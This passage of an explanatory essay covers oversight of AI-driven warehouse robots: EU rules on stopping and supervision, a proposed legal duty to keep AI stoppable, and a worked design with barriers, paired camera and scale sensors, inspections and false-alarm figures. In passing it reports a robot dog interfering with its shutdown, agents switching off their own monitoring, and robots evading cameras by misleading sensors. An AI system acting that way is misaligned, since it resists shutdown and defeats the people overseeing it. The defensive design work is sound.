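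- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given the command.

A commercial robot that interfered with its shutdown as the robot dog did would seem to break the last of these rules, and an inspector would not need to establish what the model intended.

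The regulation is less clear about physical deception of sensors. Its corruption rules concern software, data and the hardware that transmits them, and these don't obviously include the light that enters a lens. Another clause requires that external radiation not interfere with a machine's operation. That might cover a false signal sent to a sensor, but it would hardly cover a robot that stands where a camera misreads it.

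Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function where relevant, and must be unable to operate when that function is inactive. It lets a supervisor remotely receive information and alerts, stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor can give these commands only when they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch all the time. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, and it must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles.

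This comes close to a legal requirement for oversight, but the information may come entirely from the machine. The regulation requires the machine to give a complete and accurate view, but doesn't require an external sensor to check it. If the robot's software reported the wrong aisle, the manufacturer would be in breach, but the supervisor might never find out. The law leaves most external monitoring to the site, because an ordinary ceiling camera is not machinery and counts as a safety component only if someone sells it for that purpose.

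Machine makers asked for the corruption rules to be postponed to 11 December 2027. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), which several other trade associations signed, argued that companies needed time to train or recruit experts. IBF Solutions reported that the supporting technical standard, prEN 50742, was also late. The request does not appear to have succeeded. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a compromise that amends the regulation, describes its purpose in terms of digital documents and common specifications and mentions no such delay. An autumn 2026 seminar notice, RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, still gave the January date.

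The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

Few machines would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI today. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, includes a UK government memorandum that sets out two conditions for AI in machinery to count as high-risk. First, the AI must either work as a safety component or be able to endanger health and safety if it fails. Second, the machine must belong to a category that needs outside assessment. A model that only plans routes for a pallet robot would probably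 not count as high-risk, especially if separate safety functions protect people when it fails.

### Reporting weaknesses and keeping AI stoppable

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with digital elements, so it applies to networked cameras and the software around a robot. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and the Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. According to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited weakness or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix for a weakness, or within a month for an incident.

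These duties should help sites learn about compromised cameras sooner. They may do little about physical deception, because a camera that accurately records a misleading scene has no security flaw in the usual sense.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) proposes a broader legal duty to keep the capacity to stop an AI system at every point where somebody could halt it. Authorities could order a stop in an emergency, and both they and independent evaluators would have access to the evidence for stopping the system. For a warehouse robot, the stopping points might include the company that runs the AI model, the fleet server and the motor circuit. Halting only the model could leave the robot carrying out its last command, and halting only one robot could lead the fleet software to send another.

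Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. When a stop was possible but did not happen, people mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents, and the legal authority in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. The 80% is probably higher than the share for AI problems in general, because a system stopped in time may never appear in a collection of harms. Of 40 laws and other governance documents, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

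A working stop button also depends on someone pressing it. Perez describes a man caught in a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. An automatic stop avoids this failure but brings false alarms.

### A design for one warehouse

Suppose a site with 20 pallet robots has closed an aisle while people repair the racks. The design starts with a locked barrier across the aisle, which needs no sensor or software. It also limits the robots' top speed through a setting in their motor drives, which only an engineer with physical access can change. Motor drives run their own software, so "enforced in hardware" means in practice that the robot's AI can't rewrite the limit. The fixed limits in the Machinery Regulation and the result of the robot dog test both support this choice.

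A barrier has to open sometimes, so a ceiling camera and a floor scale also monitor the entrance. They send their readings to a safety controller, which sends the permission signal *m* to the robots. The camera, scale and controller have their own network and power supply, and the robots' software has no account on any of them. Software agents have switched off their own monitoring, which supports using a separate network, and calculations of common-cause failures support using a separate power supply. How much separation is enough is a matter of judgement, because researchers have barely studied the network links around robots.

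The camera and the scale rely on different physics, so a single cause is less likely to make both give false readings. Theory supports mixing sensors, and so does the simulated tray experiment, in which a second view improved the judge's selections. But nobody has published measurements of a camera paired with a floor scale, so choosing that pair is also a judgement.

With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the controller shouldn't pick the more plausible reading. It withdraws permission when the sensors disagree or when either one sends no fresh data for half a second. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires remote-controlled machines to stop if a validation signal doesn't arrive in time. Nuclear inspectors treat a gap in their camera record as a reason for further checks. The half-second limit is a choice that each site would have to test.

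The site also has to place the sensors far enough ahead of the workers. A robot travels some distance before the next check and while the system responds, and then it brakes:

distance = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*² / (2*a*).

Here *v* is the speed, *t*₁ the time between checks, *t*₂ the response time and *a* the braking rate. With one check a second, a response time of half a second and braking at 1 m/s², a robot needs about 3.4 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s and about 0.9 metres from 0.5 m/s. The speed limit therefore makes the monitoring more effective and a collision less harmful.

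A few other cameras only record and never stop a robot. Their verdicts go to the site's safety manager but not to the robot's developers. This design follows from the experiments with camera-based judges, because training could use every stop as a signal. Recording without stopping is acceptable only where a breach wouldn't put anyone in immediate danger. If the manager's reports lead the developers to retrain the robots, the site will also need new record-only cameras in different places, though no study shows how often this would be necessary.

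Finally, somebody inspects the site without warning. The inspector checks each robot's reported position against where it is standing, puts a known weight on the scale and walks past the cameras. The Volkswagen case supports tests that the machine and its maker can't anticipate. How often to inspect is a judgement, and random timing lengthens the average wait before an ordinary fault is inspected. If inspections come every 30 days and a fault starts at a random time, the next inspection is 15 days away on average. If each day instead has an independent 1 in 30 chance of an inspection, the average is about 30 days. A site should therefore keep its scheduled maintenance to catch wear and add unannounced visits to catch evasion.

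### The cost of false alarms

One check a second on each of 20 robots makes

20 × 86,400 = 1,728,000 checks a day.

Even a monitor with 99.999% accuracy on safe behaviour would give a false alarm in one check in 100,000, stopping work at the site needlessly about 17 times a day.

The share of alarms that are real may matter more to staff than the number of stops. If a robot enters the closed aisle once every ten days on average and the monitor detects 95% of these entries, there are 0.095 real alarms a day against 17.3 false ones, so about one alarm in 180 is real. After walking to the aisle for 100 false alarms, a worker will reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

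The site could raise alarms only for robots near the closed aisle. It could also slow a robot at the first alarm and stop it only if a second follows within ten seconds. The table uses three assumptions: robots spend 5% of their time near the aisle, a second alarm follows one false alarm in ten, and the two-alarm rule reduces detection of real entries to 90%.

| Alarm rule | False stops per day | Share of stops that are real |
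|---|---|---|
| Every alarm, everywhere | 17.3 | 0.5% |
| Only near the closed aisle | 0.86 | 10% |
| Near the aisle, after a second alarm | 0.09 | 51% |

The site would then get a false stop about once every 12 days, and half of all stops would be real. The assumptions are invented, and the last one needs particular care because most false alarms will be followed by a second if they come from something lasting, such as a reflection on the floor. The rule also gives a robot more time in the aisle. Slowing the robot to 0.5 m/s at the first alarm limits how much farther it travels, but the site should still allow for that extra distance when placing the sensors.

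Requiring the camera and the scale to agree before stopping the robot would also reduce false stops, but it would make evasion easier, as it does with paired visible and thermal cameras. It is safer to let either sensor pause the robot and require agreement only for the restart. After ten seconds, the robot could continue if both sensors show that it is outside the aisle. The Machinery Regulation allows automatic restarts that don't create a hazard, except after an emergency stop, when releasing the button may permit a restart but not trigger one. Seventeen ten-second pauses would take about three minutes of robot time a day, while seventeen five-minute visits would take nearly an hour and a half of somebody's working day.

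The automatic pauses still need attention, because a robot that causes many of them may have a fault or may be testing the boundary. A site could count the pauses for each robot and call an engineer after a robot's third in a shift. Fixing the most frequent cause, perhaps one badly placed lamp, can remove many false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. Raising the alarm threshold is quicker, but it also makes the monitor miss real entries.

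Under the European Union's regulation, designers should avoid monitoring that requires long concentration and information that overloads the operator. Operators must also be able to check at any time that warning devices work. These rules are sensible, and by their standards a supervisor who watches 20 video feeds for eight hours is a poor safeguard.

Staged breaches could also help. Once a week, an engineer could send a robot into the aisle while it is empty and time the response. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, about 70% of stops would then be either real or part of a drill. Staff would keep practising the right response, and the site would find out if an alarm had stopped reaching anyone. No study of robot sites has tested this, so the suggestion rests on judgement. Drills also can't make up for an unreliable monitor, since people who get 17 false alarms a day will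 hardly notice one drill a week.

### Privacy, expense and simpler limits

Cameras that watch robots also watch the people who work beside them. A system installed to catch a robot in the wrong aisle can also time a worker's breaks. Workers have good reason to object, and ignoring their objections can weaken oversight of the robots, because staff who resent a camera are more likely to cover it or leave it broken.

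The right sensor can remove some of the conflict between monitoring robots and protecting workers' privacy. A floor scale or a light barrier records no faces, and a camera can point at the entrance to one aisle rather than at a packing table. The site can process video on its own server and delete everything except short clips around alarms. It can also promise in writing not to use the clips to assess anyone's work. The Machinery Regulation similarly limits the use of the records it requires about a safety system's decisions. The machine must keep them for a year, solely to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks.

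Deleting recordings makes slow problems harder to find. If a robot breaks a rule so rarely that random checks take 300 shifts to reveal it, clips from the early breaches will already have been deleted. Position and weight data are less sensitive than video, so a site could keep the robots' movement records for a year and video for a month. It would lose some evidence, but that may be acceptable.

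Cost is a stronger objection for a small company. The design needs a second kind of sensor, a separate network and somebody to run inspections, and no published figures show how many incidents it would prevent. Covering every aisle twice would be hard to justify. A site can instead start with the few places where an undetected robot could do serious harm, and use barriers wherever robots don't need access.

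The most serious objection is that simple limits on force, speed and reach protect people better than any clever monitoring. The physics supports it. The energy of a moving robot is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

so a loaded robot of 800 kg has 900 joules at 1.5 m/s and 100 joules at 0.5 m/s. Cutting the speed to a third removes eight ninths of the energy, whether or not any camera is working. A robot can't evade a speed limit by misleading a sensor that the limit doesn't use. A motor drive does have to measure its own speed, but that is a much smaller thing to protect than a building full of cameras. Limits also collect no information about workers and produce few false alarms.

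Limits on speed and force make robots less useful. At the lower speed, a 60-metre trip takes two minutes instead of 40 seconds, and a robot that can't exert much force can't move a heavy pallet. Even 100 joules from an 800 kg machine can crush a foot against a rack, so a heavy robot still needs its scanner.

Limits on a robot's force and speed also fail to prevent harms that require little of either. A slow, weak robot can deliver the wrong medicine, block a fire exit, carry goods to a thief or film a confidential document. In the simulated household tests, a robot brought a toddler a knife. A site can prevent some of these harms with locks and by restricting which rooms and objects a robot can reach. The rest depend on what the robot is carrying and where it takes it, so the site needs sensors or people to check both.
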